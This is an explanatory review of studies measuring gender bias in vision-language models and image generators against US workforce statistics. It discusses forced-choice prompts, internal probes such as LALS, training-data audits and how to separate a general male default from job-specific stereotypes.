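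In the same results, "chief" is among the five most male-associated occupations and "CEO" has no consistent lean toward either gender, although both are matched to the BLS figure for chief executives, 30.6% women. The models respond to the word itself, and "chief" can also mean the head of a police force or a tribe.

A model's language component seems to affect the strength of its associations. All four LLaVA-1.6 models use the same vision encoder, but the two built on the language model Vicuna were among the less biased, while the two built on other language models were among the most biased. Training can weaken the associations. Retraining the entire language component of five models to give "yes" and "no" equal probability reduced the proportion of biased occupations from 56% to 29%, but lowered scores on a general test of ability by 17%.

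### Choosing from a list of jobs

*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tested five open models on a harder task. The models saw cropped photographs of 420 faces, 30 for each of 14 combinations of race and gender, and had to pick an occupation from 32 labels "despite the limited context". They assigned "homemaker" and "social worker" more often to women, and "business owner" and "criminal" more often to men.

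This short conference paper doesn't compare its results with workforce data, and most of its headline labels can't be matched to BLS figures. BLS doesn't count homemakers or criminals as occupations, and it classifies business owners by the work they do. Among these labels, only social workers have a usable figure. About 82% are women, so the models' association at least has the same direction as the workforce data.

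The researchers also asked the models to explain their choices. One model cited a smile as a reason both for labeling a man an engineer and for labeling a woman a homemaker. Desai and colleagues suspect that such explanations are rationalizations, which fits this example well. They also report that asking for reasons reduced the skew in some results, but their example is a drop from 8 predictions of "criminal" to 5, which is too few to show much.

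### Closed models

Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal the probabilities behind each answer, so researchers have to count answers instead. Xiao and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, and found nearly three times as much bias in Gemini-Pro. They used only ten job pairs, chosen because open models had shown large effects on them, so the result doesn't establish how either model behaves across the workforce. The journal version, *GenderBias-VL* (2025), tests 19 open models instead of 15 on the same 177 occupations.

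Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) included two newer closed models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the five they tested in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They edited only the faces in 48 real photographs of people in six occupations, producing ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of race and gender. They then showed the models two versions of the same photograph and required them to choose one. The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the people who would feel safer to approach.

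The direction of the gender effect depended on the question, even though the pictures were the same. Chen and colleagues didn't ask the models to infer an occupation, and they used BLS data only to motivate their choice of occupations and groups, so their results can't be compared with the share of women in each job.

As of December 2026, no published counterfactual test appears to compare closed models released that year with BLS shares. Such a test could work without access to the models' probabilities. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the models' final answers, nine of the ten most gender-skewed occupations stayed the same. Refusals may be a bigger obstacle. Chen and colleagues had to discard 19.2% of their comparisons, mostly because a model declined to choose.

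## What a model assumes when gender cannot be seen

A model's default is the gender it assigns to a person when the picture gives no evidence either way, as with a firefighter in a mask and full gear. Counterfactual pairs can't measure it, because they always show or state the person's gender.

Of all the tests, this one comes closest to measuring a prior belief about an occupation, meaning the odds a model would start from before taking the person's appearance into account. Bayes' rule shows why. For people in a given occupation,

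$$\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{picture})}{P(\text{man}\mid\text{picture})}=\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})}\times\frac{P(\text{picture}\mid\text{woman})}{P(\text{picture}\mid\text{man})}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the picture indicates one gender over the other. If a man and a woman would look the same in it, the fraction is 1 and the odds equal the prior odds. An observer who relied on BLS figures would then put the odds that a hairdresser whose face isn't visible is a woman at 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1.

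### Fifteen occupations and four models

Marin-Llobet and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, about 60 for each. A person checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender. The researchers then tested four small open models: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5.

Each model got two prompts. The open prompt was "Describe what this person is doing". The forced-choice prompt was "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", which the model had to answer in one word. The table gives the percentage of forced-choice answers that were "female" for eight of the occupations.

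| Occupation | Women in the workforce, 2025 | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 37% | 42% | 12% | 12% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 12% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% |
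| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

Across all 15 occupations, Qwen2-VL answered "female" for an average of 23.9% of the pictures, while women made up an average of 58.3% of the workforce. The correlation between the two was 0.55, so the model tended to answer "female" more often for jobs with more women. With only 15 occupations, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.83. Leaving out florists and makeup artists, whose workforce figures don't appear in the BLS table, lowers the correlation to 0.50. The other three models have correlations of 0.52 to 0.58 and answered "female" for an average of 12.5% to 23.9% of the pictures.

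These percentages measure how often the models output "female", not the probability they assign to it. A model that always outputs its more likely word would produce 0% "female" for firefighters and 100% for hairdressers, even if its probabilities matched the workforce data exactly.

A fairer test is therefore whether a model's usual answer matches the occupation's majority gender. Qwen2-VL's does in nine of the 15 occupations, including all six majority-male occupations but only three of the nine majority-female ones. The other models match in seven to nine, and a model that always answered "male" would match in six.

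Pilots are the only occupation that any of the four models labeled female more often than the workforce share. Qwen2-VL labeled 37% of pilots female, compared with 7.0% in the workforce, so it wasn't assuming that every worker was a man. It labeled the same percentage of librarians female, although 84.9% of librarians are women. The models may have mistaken some of the uniformed figures for flight attendants, but the study doesn't test that.

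The male default also varies a lot between jobs that women mostly do. Women make up similar shares of nurses and hairdressers, yet Qwen2-VL labeled 67% of the nurses "female" and only 12% of the hairdressers. Neither the workforce share nor a uniform male default can explain that difference.

### How well the pictures hide gender

The study has no human comparison group for the forced-choice question. If people split evenly over the hairdresser pictures, the default to "male" would be the models' own. If people also mostly answered "male", either the figures look male or people share the default. A check by one person doesn't settle this, since people differ in how readily they guess.

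The choice of generator probably doesn't explain the male answers. Balestri found that the same generator mostly draws women when a prompt doesn't specify gender, although prompts for faceless figures may give different results.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also tested ten real photographs each of construction workers and nurses, and report that the models' answers closely matched those for the generated pictures. But this model's answers for those two occupations are what their workforces would suggest, "male" for construction workers and mostly "female" for nurses. The surprising cases, such as hairdressers and babysitters, rest entirely on generated pictures.

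### Measuring associations inside a model

A model's answer may not reflect everything it has encoded about a picture. To look inside, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). It uses the vectors for patches of the image, called visual tokens, which change from layer to layer. The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of female words ("woman", "mother", "she") and male words ("man", "father", "he"), and mark them +1 and −1.
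2. Take one visual token at one layer and project it into the space of the model's text embeddings.
3. Find the 20 words nearest to it by cosine similarity and average their marks.
4. Average the results over the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores, positive or negative, to get a score for the picture.
5. Repeat this at other layers to see how the score changes on the way to the answer.

For token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the third step is

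$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k}g_i$$

where $k$ is 20, $N_k$ is the set of nearest words and $g_i$ is each word's mark. If 14 of the 20 words are female and six are male, the score is (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.4. The scale runs from −1 (only male words) to +1 (only female words).

The projection comes from *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which compares visual tokens with the vectors a model produces for words in real captions. For example, the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower can describe an image patch that shows a tower clock. Across 15 models, 68% of visual tokens had at least one fitting description by this method, as rated by a judge model, compared with 24% and 32% for two older methods.

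Marin-Llobet and colleagues ran several controls. Ten pictures without people had an average score of +0.001, and adding a man or a woman to a scene produced a male or female signal in the right place. Shuffling the gender marks on the words removed 98% of the signal. Using 10 or 50 nearest words instead of 20 changed the gap between male and female scores by less than 15%. (The published list has only 42 words, so the full reference set must have more entries than that.)

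They also trained a separate classifier on 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible. On the ambiguous pictures, its estimates correlated with LALS at 0.52. The two methods therefore pick up some of the same information, but much of what LALS measures is something else or noise.

### Three groups of occupations

The researchers sorted the occupations by whether LALS leaned male or female in the middle layers and by which forced answer was more common across the four models.

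For firefighters, construction workers and several other jobs, LALS and the models' answers were both male. This group also included maids and cleaners, despite the high female workforce share that the study assigns to them. For nurses and makeup artists, both were female. For the remaining jobs, including hairdressers, florists, babysitters and preschool teachers, LALS leaned female but the models mostly answered "male".

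No occupation had both a male-leaning score and mostly "female" answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues take this as a sign that models suppress only female associations. This is weak evidence, because only nurses and makeup artists got mostly "female" answers, so only those two could have been exceptions.

The scores also change across the model's layers. In the first group, the male signal lasts to the final layer and often grows. For nurses and makeup artists, the female signal peaks about 70 to 80% of the way through the model, then weakens but stays female. In the mixed group, the female signal peaks lower and drops sharply near the end, sometimes becoming male. Hairdressers, for example, have female LALS scores halfway through the model and roughly neutral or male scores just before it answers. The drop is mildest in LLaVA, where female signals shrink toward zero without turning male.

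When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL only occupation names, the female signal for nurses, florists and librarians grew in the late layers. They conclude that the loss of this signal is specific to images.

A flaw in the projection could produce the same pattern. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues report that LatentLens gave poor descriptions at some layers of three models, including Qwen2-VL-7B. They traced the problem to "hub neighbours", a few word vectors that are nearest to most visual tokens whatever the picture shows.

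If male words became hubs in the late layers, every picture would shift toward "male" there. Jobs would then seem to keep a male signal but lose a female one, while text without pictures would be unaffected. LALS uses its own word list, so it may not have this problem, but neither paper tests the possibility. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked how much their results depend on the projection. Recalculating LALS with Krojer and colleagues' correction, which rescales each dimension of the vectors, would test this directly.

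### Changing the signal

The evidence that the middle layers affect the answers is stronger, because the researchers changed the signal there. They calculated a gender direction, the average difference between the vectors for female and male words, and removed it from Qwen2-VL's visual tokens at layer 16. "Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, and stayed at 0% for firefighters. Each percentage comes from only 20 pictures.

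Removing the gender direction made the answers more male rather than more balanced. This is consistent with the model defaulting to "male" when it has less information about gender.

The reverse experiment used three occupations from the mixed group. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised Qwen2-VL's "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, whereas a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The female direction raised LLaVA's "female" answers to about 97%. These experiments show that the signal in the middle layers can determine the answer, but not what weakens it later.

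Clothing color also changes the signal. The researchers edited pictures of construction workers and nurses, changing only the color of one item of clothing. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue scrubs.

Clothing color complicates the comparison with the workforce. A picture can hide the worker's face and body but still contain a color that the model associates with women. The model's default gender for "nurse" therefore depends partly on the clothing in the generated images, and a set with more pink scrubs could bring the model's answers closer to the BLS figure without any change in the model.

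To find out when the associations arise, the researchers compared Qwen2-VL with its base version, which has not had instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests). The base version showed much the same pattern, including a milder late loss of female signal. They conclude that the first stage of training creates the asymmetry and instruction tuning strengthens it. Their conclusion is reasonable for Qwen2-VL, but they compared only one pair of models.

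### Whether a forced answer reveals a belief

With the open prompt, by contrast, the two Qwen models and InternVL described almost every worker in neutral terms, such as "the person". Only LLaVA often mentioned a gender. It did so in about a quarter of its answers, and 86% of those described the worker as male. It described 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of maids and cleaners as men.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that training has taught the models to avoid mentioning gender, and that the forced-choice prompt exposes their underlying gender associations. Research with text-only questions gives this some support. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models abstain at significant rates when asked which genders they associate with physical descriptions. A neutral answer can therefore result from training, so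 it doesn't show that a model has no association.

But LLaVA's answers about hairdressers suggest that a forced choice can change the gender a model assigns, not just reveal one that its open answer left out. With the open prompt, which didn't ask about gender, LLaVA described 27% of the 60 hairdressers (about 16) as women and 8% as men. With the forced choice, it labeled 97% of the same pictures male and only two female, so at least 14 pictures went from "woman" to "male."

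The order of the options may be one reason the models answer "male" so often. The forced-choice prompt always lists "male" before "female", and Xiao and colleagues found that some models, including versions of LLaVA, choose mainly by an option's position. A preference for the first option would raise the number of "male" answers in every occupation and look just like a male default. It can't be the whole explanation, since all four models usually answered "female" for makeup artists. Reversing the options in half the questions would show how much their order matters.

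Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of question format more directly. They gave three small models the same 360 text-only questions about gender as multiple choice, as statements to rate on a scale and as open questions. Mistral-7B was the most biased of the three with multiple choice and the least biased with open questions. Open questions lowered measured bias largely because the models more often declined to pick anyone. With multiple choice, the order of the options sometimes changed the apparent direction of the bias.

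Asking a model to choose between two people can also bring out a gender preference that asking about each person separately doesn't. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) give the example of a school hiring a math teacher. A model can be asked whether the school should hire Mary, or whether it should hire Mary or James. In text-only tests of ten models, choosing between two people generally produced much stronger gender preferences, even though the researchers swapped the order of the options. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made those preferences even stronger.

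Something similar may happen with questions about pictures. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to list visual cues before guessing gender, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the job isn't gender-specific, then answered "male". They interpret this as the model overriding a stereotype, but a written explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, as Desai and colleagues' example of the smile suggests.

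Marcuzzi and colleagues also added the option "Prefer not to answer", which the models chose 80.5 to 99.7% of the time on a set of ambiguous stories about gender. In the remaining answers, the preference shrank in nine of the ten models, in one case from 34.2 to 5.4 percentage points. Forcing a model to choose can therefore add answers that are more biased than those it gives when it can abstain. The researchers argue that a neutral option barely changes the preference in the remaining answers, which holds for some of their other tests.

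A probability would be more informative than a one-word answer. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the model an unfinished sentence that names the occupation and compares the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. Using this method on the faceless hairdressers would show whether the "male" answers come from a slight or a strong lean, and it would avoid listing two options in a fixed order.

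A forced answer is therefore evidence that the model leans towards one gender, but the size of the lean depends partly on the question. Differences between occupations are more reliable than the overall share of "female" answers, because a preference for the word "male" would affect nurses and hairdressers alike. The gap between those two jobs, with 67% and 12% "female" answers, must come mainly from the occupations or their pictures.

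### Robots in place of workers

An earlier benchmark hid gender by replacing the workers with robots. In *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Sathe, Jain and Sitaram (2024) took occupations from a BLS list and had ChatGPT write short descriptions of people doing each job. DALL-E 3 then drew a humanoid robot doing the same thing. The researchers removed unclear cases, leaving 1,016 text-image pairs.

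They asked five models for the gender of the figure and offered three answers: "male", "female" and "no preference". The prompt named the occupation, so a model couldn't mistake a hairdresser for a barber. A second version of the prompt also described what the figure was doing. The table gives the share of "no preference" answers for the first version, and the share of "female" among the remaining answers for both versions, calculated from the published scores.

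| Model | "No preference", job named | "Female" among the rest, job named | "Female" among the rest, job and action given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16.3% | 27% | 21% |
| ViP-LLaVA | 5.3% | 85% | 70% |
| CoDi | 1.1% | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-4V | 95.3% | 15% | 85% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 96.5% | 14% | 26% |

The three open models rarely used the neutral option in this version, so offering it doesn't by itself make answers neutral. LLaVA and CoDi leaned male, as the four models in the newer study did. But ViP-LLaVA leaned strongly female, which means a male default isn't universal among generative VLMs. It leaned female even when "male" was listed first, so word order can't explain its answers.

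The two closed models, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, answered "no preference" more than 90% of the time. Their remaining answers are too few to establish which gender either model defaults to. GPT-4V's lean reversed when the prompt described the action, but the model gave a gender for only about 48 pictures with one version of the prompt and 41 with the other. Both models date from 2023, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested only open models, so neither study shows what the leading closed models of 2026 assume.

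To combine the two kinds of answer, Sathe and colleagues use a neutrality score. With $f$ "female", $m$ "male" and $n$ neutral answers to $N$ questions, it is

$$\frac{\min(f,m)+n}{\max(f,m)+N}$$

The score is 1 if every answer is neutral and 0 if every answer names the same gender. An even split between male and female with no neutral answers scores one third, so a high score means that most answers were neutral, not that they matched the workforce. A model that labeled every hairdresser female and every firefighter male would match the direction of the gender imbalance in the BLS data for both jobs but score 0 on each. When the prompt named only the job, LLaVA scored 0.24 and GPT-4V scored 0.92.

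The question's wording mattered here too. Sathe and colleagues asked the models to act as a casting director and replace the robot with Brad Pitt, Angelina Jolie or neither. LLaVA's male lean almost disappeared. When the prompt named only the job, it chose Jolie in about 47% of the cases where it picked one of the two actors. CoDi still strongly favored Pitt. Casting is a different task from guessing a worker's gender, and a model may associate either actor with particular roles. Still, if LLaVA had a fixed belief about the gender of each occupation, more of its male lean should have remained.

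Images of robots give fewer gender cues, such as build and hair, than images of faceless people, but asking about a robot's gender is stranger. "No preference" is a sensible answer for a robot, and an answer of "male" may reflect an association between men and robots rather than between men and the occupation.

Sathe and colleagues also compared the gender each model favored for each profession with US workforce data. They found discrepancies but didn't report a correlation or the average size of the gap. Most models favored the same gender across nearly all professions, which suggests a general default toward one gender more than a separate estimate for each job.

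## What a divergence shows about learned stereotypes

When a model's association with an occupation differs from the workforce, researchers often conclude that the model has learned a stereotype. Richter and colleagues describe a line of research that treats labor statistics as the truth and any deviation from them as bias. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model links an occupation with women more or less strongly than the workforce share suggests.
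2. An unprejudiced observer would expect the workforce share.
3. Therefore the difference is a stereotype that the model learned.

A stereotype here is a belief about who does a particular job. A tendency to picture men regardless of the job is also a bias, but it isn't a belief about any particular job, such as hairdressing.

A gap between a model's gender associations and Bureau of Labor Statistics workforce data shows a learned stereotype only if the measurement is right, a fair-minded observer would have no good reason to expect a different figure, and nothing except a stereotype can produce a gap. In practice, a gap can come from the training data, people's beliefs about jobs, a general male default or the measurement itself, and the size of the gap alone isn't enough to identify the source.

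### What the training pictures contain

A model could reproduce its training pictures exactly and still differ from the workforce, because the pictures differ from it. If $m$ is the model's percentage of women in an occupation, $w$ the workforce share and $t$ the percentage in the training pictures, the gap splits into two parts:

$$m-w=(m-t)+(t-w)$$

Only the first part is the model's own contribution.

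Web pictures show too few women compared with the workforce, but the average shortfall is small. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories and paid people to label the faces. They were able to match 685 of the occupations to BLS figures for 2019. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the pictures averaged 0.15 and the workforce 0.08, which correspond to 57.5% and 54% men. The shortfall of women was therefore 3.5 percentage points, compared with 20 to 31 points for the Stable Diffusion versions that Gupta and Brown tested. The occupations differ and search results aren't a training set, but the overall gender balance of web pictures seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

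Girrbach and colleagues audited LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures used to train several open versions of CLIP. They had three VLMs label the gender of people in a sample of the pictures, trained a classifier mainly on the labels that all three agreed on, and ran it on the whole collection. It labeled 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures. Two human annotators checked 648 images and found no confusion between men and women, but they found that the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

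About 42% of the people in the pictures were men, 35% were women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. Girrbach and colleagues write that this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. That seems too strong. Without the unclear or mixed cases, men are about 55% of the people in the pictures, close to their 53% share of US workers. An imbalance this small could produce a strong default only if something amplified it, for example if a model always gave its likelier answer.

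The more informative part of the audit goes word by word. For 2,261 social categories, including "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers found the captions that contain the word and calculated the percentage of women among pictures showing only men or only women. They compared this with CLIP's similarity scores and with the percentage of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of the same category. A straight line from the training data predicted 57 to 71% of the variation in CLIP's scores, depending on which photographs they used to measure them, and 63 to 64% of the variation in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. (Those versions learned from a larger LAION collection, which the researchers expect to be similar.)

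This is strong evidence that models get much of their ordering of jobs and roles from the training data. It doesn't mean that the data explain 60 to 70% of the gap between models and the workforce, because the audit used no workforce figures. The statistic, like a correlation, also ignores overall levels, so a generator could show far too few women in every category and still score 100%. The audit's appendix suggests that something like this happens. Many categories with mostly women in the training pictures still produced mostly men in Stable Diffusion, and evenly balanced categories tended to lean male in CLIP.

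The audit also bears on the second premise. Among pictures with a person in them, 603,457 captions mention the United States and 601,939 mention India, followed by France, China and Japan. Captions of American pictures may often leave out the country, so these counts probably understate the American share. Still, an unprejudiced observer who learned about jobs from these pictures would have no particular reason to arrive at the US workforce figures.

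### Captions that mention gender

The training share $t$ depends on which captions a researcher counts. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion amplified the gender bias in its training data by an average of 12.57 points, but by only 4.35 points when they compared the prompts with similar training captions.

In the training data, 68% of pictures of female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30% of pictures of male mechanics. Pictures captioned "mechanic" without a gender word therefore show men more often than mechanic pictures overall, and the test prompts also leave out gender words. Dropping captions with gender words lowered the amplification to 8.66 points.

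The same word can also refer to different things in the captions and the generated images. "President" in a caption often means the head of a company or a club, but Stable Diffusion draws heads of state. Choosing the captions closest in wording to the prompts lowered the amplification to 6.76 points on its own.

Women made up, for example, 10% of the engineers that Stable Diffusion drew and 16% of actual engineers in the 2023 figures that Gupta and Brown use. The total gap is −6 points whichever captions are used, but where it seems to arise depends on that choice.

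| Captions counted | Women in the training pictures | Training data minus workforce | Model minus training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that mention an engineer | 25% | +9 | −15 |
| Only those without gender words | 10% | −6 | 0 |

When all captions are included, women make up a larger share of engineers in the web data than in the actual workforce, and the model reduces that share. When only comparable captions are included, the whole gap between the model and the workforce was already present in the web data.

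Seshadri and colleagues also used training captions as prompts, which cut the average amplification to 0.68 points. Much of that drop is trivial, because some captions state the gender, as in "female mechanic". Captions without gender words are a better test, and they gave an average of 2.05 points, which is still small. But these averages leave out occupations whose majority gender switched between the training data and the generated images. A male default would do the most damage in those occupations, so low amplification in the rest can't rule out such a default.

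A model can have learned a stereotype even when the gap traces to its training data. If people write "female mechanic" for a woman and just "mechanic" for a man, they are treating men as the normal mechanics, and a model that copies the habit has learned the stereotype from them. The matched comparison does undermine the claim that the model made the imbalance worse.

### What people believe about jobs

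If models learn stereotypes from people, their associations should match people's beliefs where those beliefs differ from the workforce data. Testing this requires a second benchmark, with ratings of how strongly people associate each job with men or women.

People estimate the gender makeup of occupations quite well. In *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015) compared people's estimates of the percentage of women in 205 occupations and social roles with actual British figures, and found a correlation of 0.849. The correlation was only 0.273 for another 85 roles whose names poorly matched the official categories.

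A high correlation doesn't make the estimates accurate, as Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016), in *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, point out. The best-fitting line for the 205 roles was

$$\text{estimated share of women}=0.242+0.479\times\text{true share}$$

The line predicts that people will estimate 29% women for a job with 10% women, and 67% for a job with 90%. People's estimates are too close to the middle, but they don't lean toward either gender overall, since a job with 50% women gets an estimate of 48%. Some of the flattening may come from the questionnaire, which had steps of ten points and may have discouraged extreme answers. Some of it comes from official tables that record 0% when there are too few women to count. When those jobs are excluded, the slope rises to 0.564.

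So ordinary people don't expect the workforce share either, and the second premise describes an ideal observer who has read the BLS tables. A model that learned from people's writing and pictures could differ from the workforce data simply because people's estimates differ from it.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, tested ten text-only language models. For each of 106 occupations, they asked each model for 75 story openings about a character in that job and inferred the character's gender from the name. They compared the results with BLS shares and with ratings from a 2003 study, in which people had placed each job on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male).

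The models wrote about far too many women, with the share of men averaging 14 to 29 percentage points below the workforce figure, depending on the model. Yet all ten models ranked occupations by gender in an order closer to the human ratings than to the workforce data. Kendall's tau averaged 0.65 with the ratings and 0.56 with the BLS data, which means the models ordered about 82% of pairs of occupations the same way as the ratings and 78% the same way as the workforce data. A model can therefore have a strong female default and stereotyped associations at the same time.

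The four-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The ratings apply to the exact words in the prompts, whereas BLS puts "writer" and "author" in one category. Poor matches between words and categories greatly weakened the correlation in Garnham and colleagues' study. The ratings would therefore have an advantage even if the models had learned only from the workforce. The ratings are also 20 years older than the BLS figures, so they may partly reflect an older workforce that the training text describes.

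No published study appears to have compared a VLM with both workforce shares and human stereotype ratings. The nearest is the work of Guilbeault and colleagues on search images, which were more male than public opinion by only about one percentage point on average, across nearly 3,000 categories. For a VLM, a researcher could fit both benchmarks at once:

$$m_i=a+b\,w_i+c\,s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of women that people believe occupation $i$ has. If $c$ is clearly positive, then among jobs with the same workforce share, the model shows more women in those that people think of as female. If beliefs and workforce shares have a correlation of 0.85, estimating $b$ or $c$ takes about 3.6 times as many occupations as it would if they were unrelated. The most useful jobs are those where people's beliefs differ from the workforce share. Financial managers, whom one model linked with men despite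 their small female majority, may be among them.

### Separating a male default from job stereotypes

Fitting a line to the model's shares can separate a male default, which affects every job, from stereotypes about particular jobs, provided that the researcher reads the line at the right place:

$$m_i=50+d+b\,(w_i-50)$$

The slope $b$ is how many points the model's percentage rises for each extra point in the workforce. The default $d$ is how far the line lies from an even split for a job with 50% women. A model that matches the workforce has $b=1$ and $d=0$. The usual formula for the slope is

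$$b=\frac{\sum_i(w_i-\bar w)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sum_i(w_i-\bar w)^2}$$

The table gives three invented generators. The first is the one from the section on agreement, which shows women at half their workforce share.

| Women in the workforce | Half the share | Default only | Exaggeration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| 30% | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 35% | 60% | 74% |
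| 90% | 45% | 80% | 98% |
| **Slope $b$** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| **Default $d$** | −25 | −10 | 0 |

For the first generator, the slope is 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.5, and the line passes through 25% at the midpoint, so $d$ is −25. All three generators have a correlation of 1 with the workforce, so correlation can't distinguish them. The ordinary intercept, which is the line's value for a job with no women, can't either. It is 0 for the first generator, which would suggest no default, and 24% for the people in the British study, who have almost no default.

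The same calculation works on published results.

| Source | Line at 50% women | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| People's estimates (Gygax and colleagues) | 48% | 0.48 |
| 13 image generators (Contreras) | 38% | 1.10 |
| Four versions of Stable Diffusion (Gupta and Brown) | 23% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2-VL, forced choice (Marin-Llobet and colleagues) | 20% | 0.42 |
| LLaVA, forced choice (Marin-Llobet and colleagues) | 10% | 0.25 |

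The two lines for image generators are rough because they rest on two or three group averages. The two forced-choice lines use 15 occupations each. For Qwen2-VL, the 95% confidence interval at the midpoint runs from about 6 to 35%, so the male default is clear. The slope is much less certain. Leaving out florists and makeup artists, whose workforce figures are doubtful, lowers it from 0.42 to 0.31 but changes the midpoint only from 20 to 18%.

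For an occupation where women are half the workforce, all four lines fitted to models put women's share well below 50%, while people's estimates don't. Exaggerated job stereotypes would produce a slope above 1, and only the 13 generators that Contreras tested have one. The unfitted figures for occupations near the middle also show too few women. Women are 48% of scientists in Gupta and Brown's workforce figures but 1 to 18% of the scientists that Stable Diffusion drew. *The Digital Mirror*, the Finnish study, found that DALL-E 3 has a very large male default in balanced occupations and Ideogram has almost none, so the default isn't an inevitable result of learning from web pictures.

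As with the 13 image generators, percentage points are a poor unit for measuring a default. A default that halves the odds of drawing a woman turns 10% into 5.3%, 50% into 33.3% and 90% into 81.8%. Those gaps are 4.7, 16.7 and 8.2 points, although the default is the same throughout. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the odds solves this:

$$\ln\frac{m_i}{100-m_i}=\alpha+\beta\ln\frac{w_i}{100-w_i}$$

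The halving gives $\alpha=\ln 0.5=-0.69$ and $\beta=1$. The logarithm is undefined for occupations where the model shows no women, so a study with many of those should fit a logistic regression to the counts.

An occupation's distance from the fitted line can be more informative about stereotypes than the line's slope. Qwen2-VL's line predicts 36% "female" answers for nurses and 38% for hairdressers, but the model's actual figures are 67% and 12%. A stereotype of nurses as women, on top of the model's default, could explain the result for nurses. Few people think of hairdressing as a man's job, so something in the pictures is a likelier cause of the result for hairdressers than a stereotype.

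A default toward one gender should also appear when no job is involved. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that generated pictures generally show men by default, including for gender-neutral prompts. The researchers suspect that generators amplify stereotypes outside work too, but they could measure amplification only for occupations, because other activities have no equivalent of workforce statistics.

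The male default has no settled explanation. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that it is fully explained by men being more common in the training data, because it appears even in occupations where the pictures aren't mostly of men. They point to a similar habit in people, who often take "a person" to mean a man. If models learned that habit, the bias is real and came from people, but it isn't a stereotype about hairdressers or librarians.

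### Bias scores that depend on the background

The first premise assumes that the score measures a response to gender. Hirota and colleagues, in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested this assumption on four widely used collections of real photographs labeled by gender. They first checked how much the photographs of men differ from those of women in everything other than the people. A simple program given only a list of the objects in each photograph guessed the person's gender correctly 71 to 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. Guesses based only on the background, with the person blacked out, were correct 58 to 66% of the time.

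The researchers then altered the photographs in ways that didn't affect how people recognized gender, and remeasured bias in six generative VLMs and five CLIP-type encoders. For the generative models, the bias score was the difference between how often the model answered "yes" for men and for women to questions about traits, skills and jobs.

| Alteration | Effect on the bias score |
|---|---|
| Masking 10% of the objects | Changed by 20% on average for LLaVA-OneVision and 17% for one CLIP model |
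| Slightly blurring the background | Changed by up to 175% for generative VLMs and 43% for CLIP-type models |
| Shifting the hue | Usually under 10%, at most 26% for generative VLMs |
| Changing the brightness | Under 10% in nearly all cases |

Brightness hardly differs between photographs of men and women in three of the four collections, so it serves as a control. Its small effect suggests that the larger changes come from objects and backgrounds associated with one gender. On one collection, masking objects also moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased of the generative models to the second most biased.

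The largest percentages may overstate the problem because they are relative to the original score, and the researchers excluded only scores below half a percentage point. A gap that grows from 0.6 to 1.6 points would count as a change of 167%. Masking can also remove real evidence about a person's job, such as a tool, in which case the model's answer should change. The results are a good reason to distrust small gaps and rankings of models, but much less reason to doubt a gap of 40 points.

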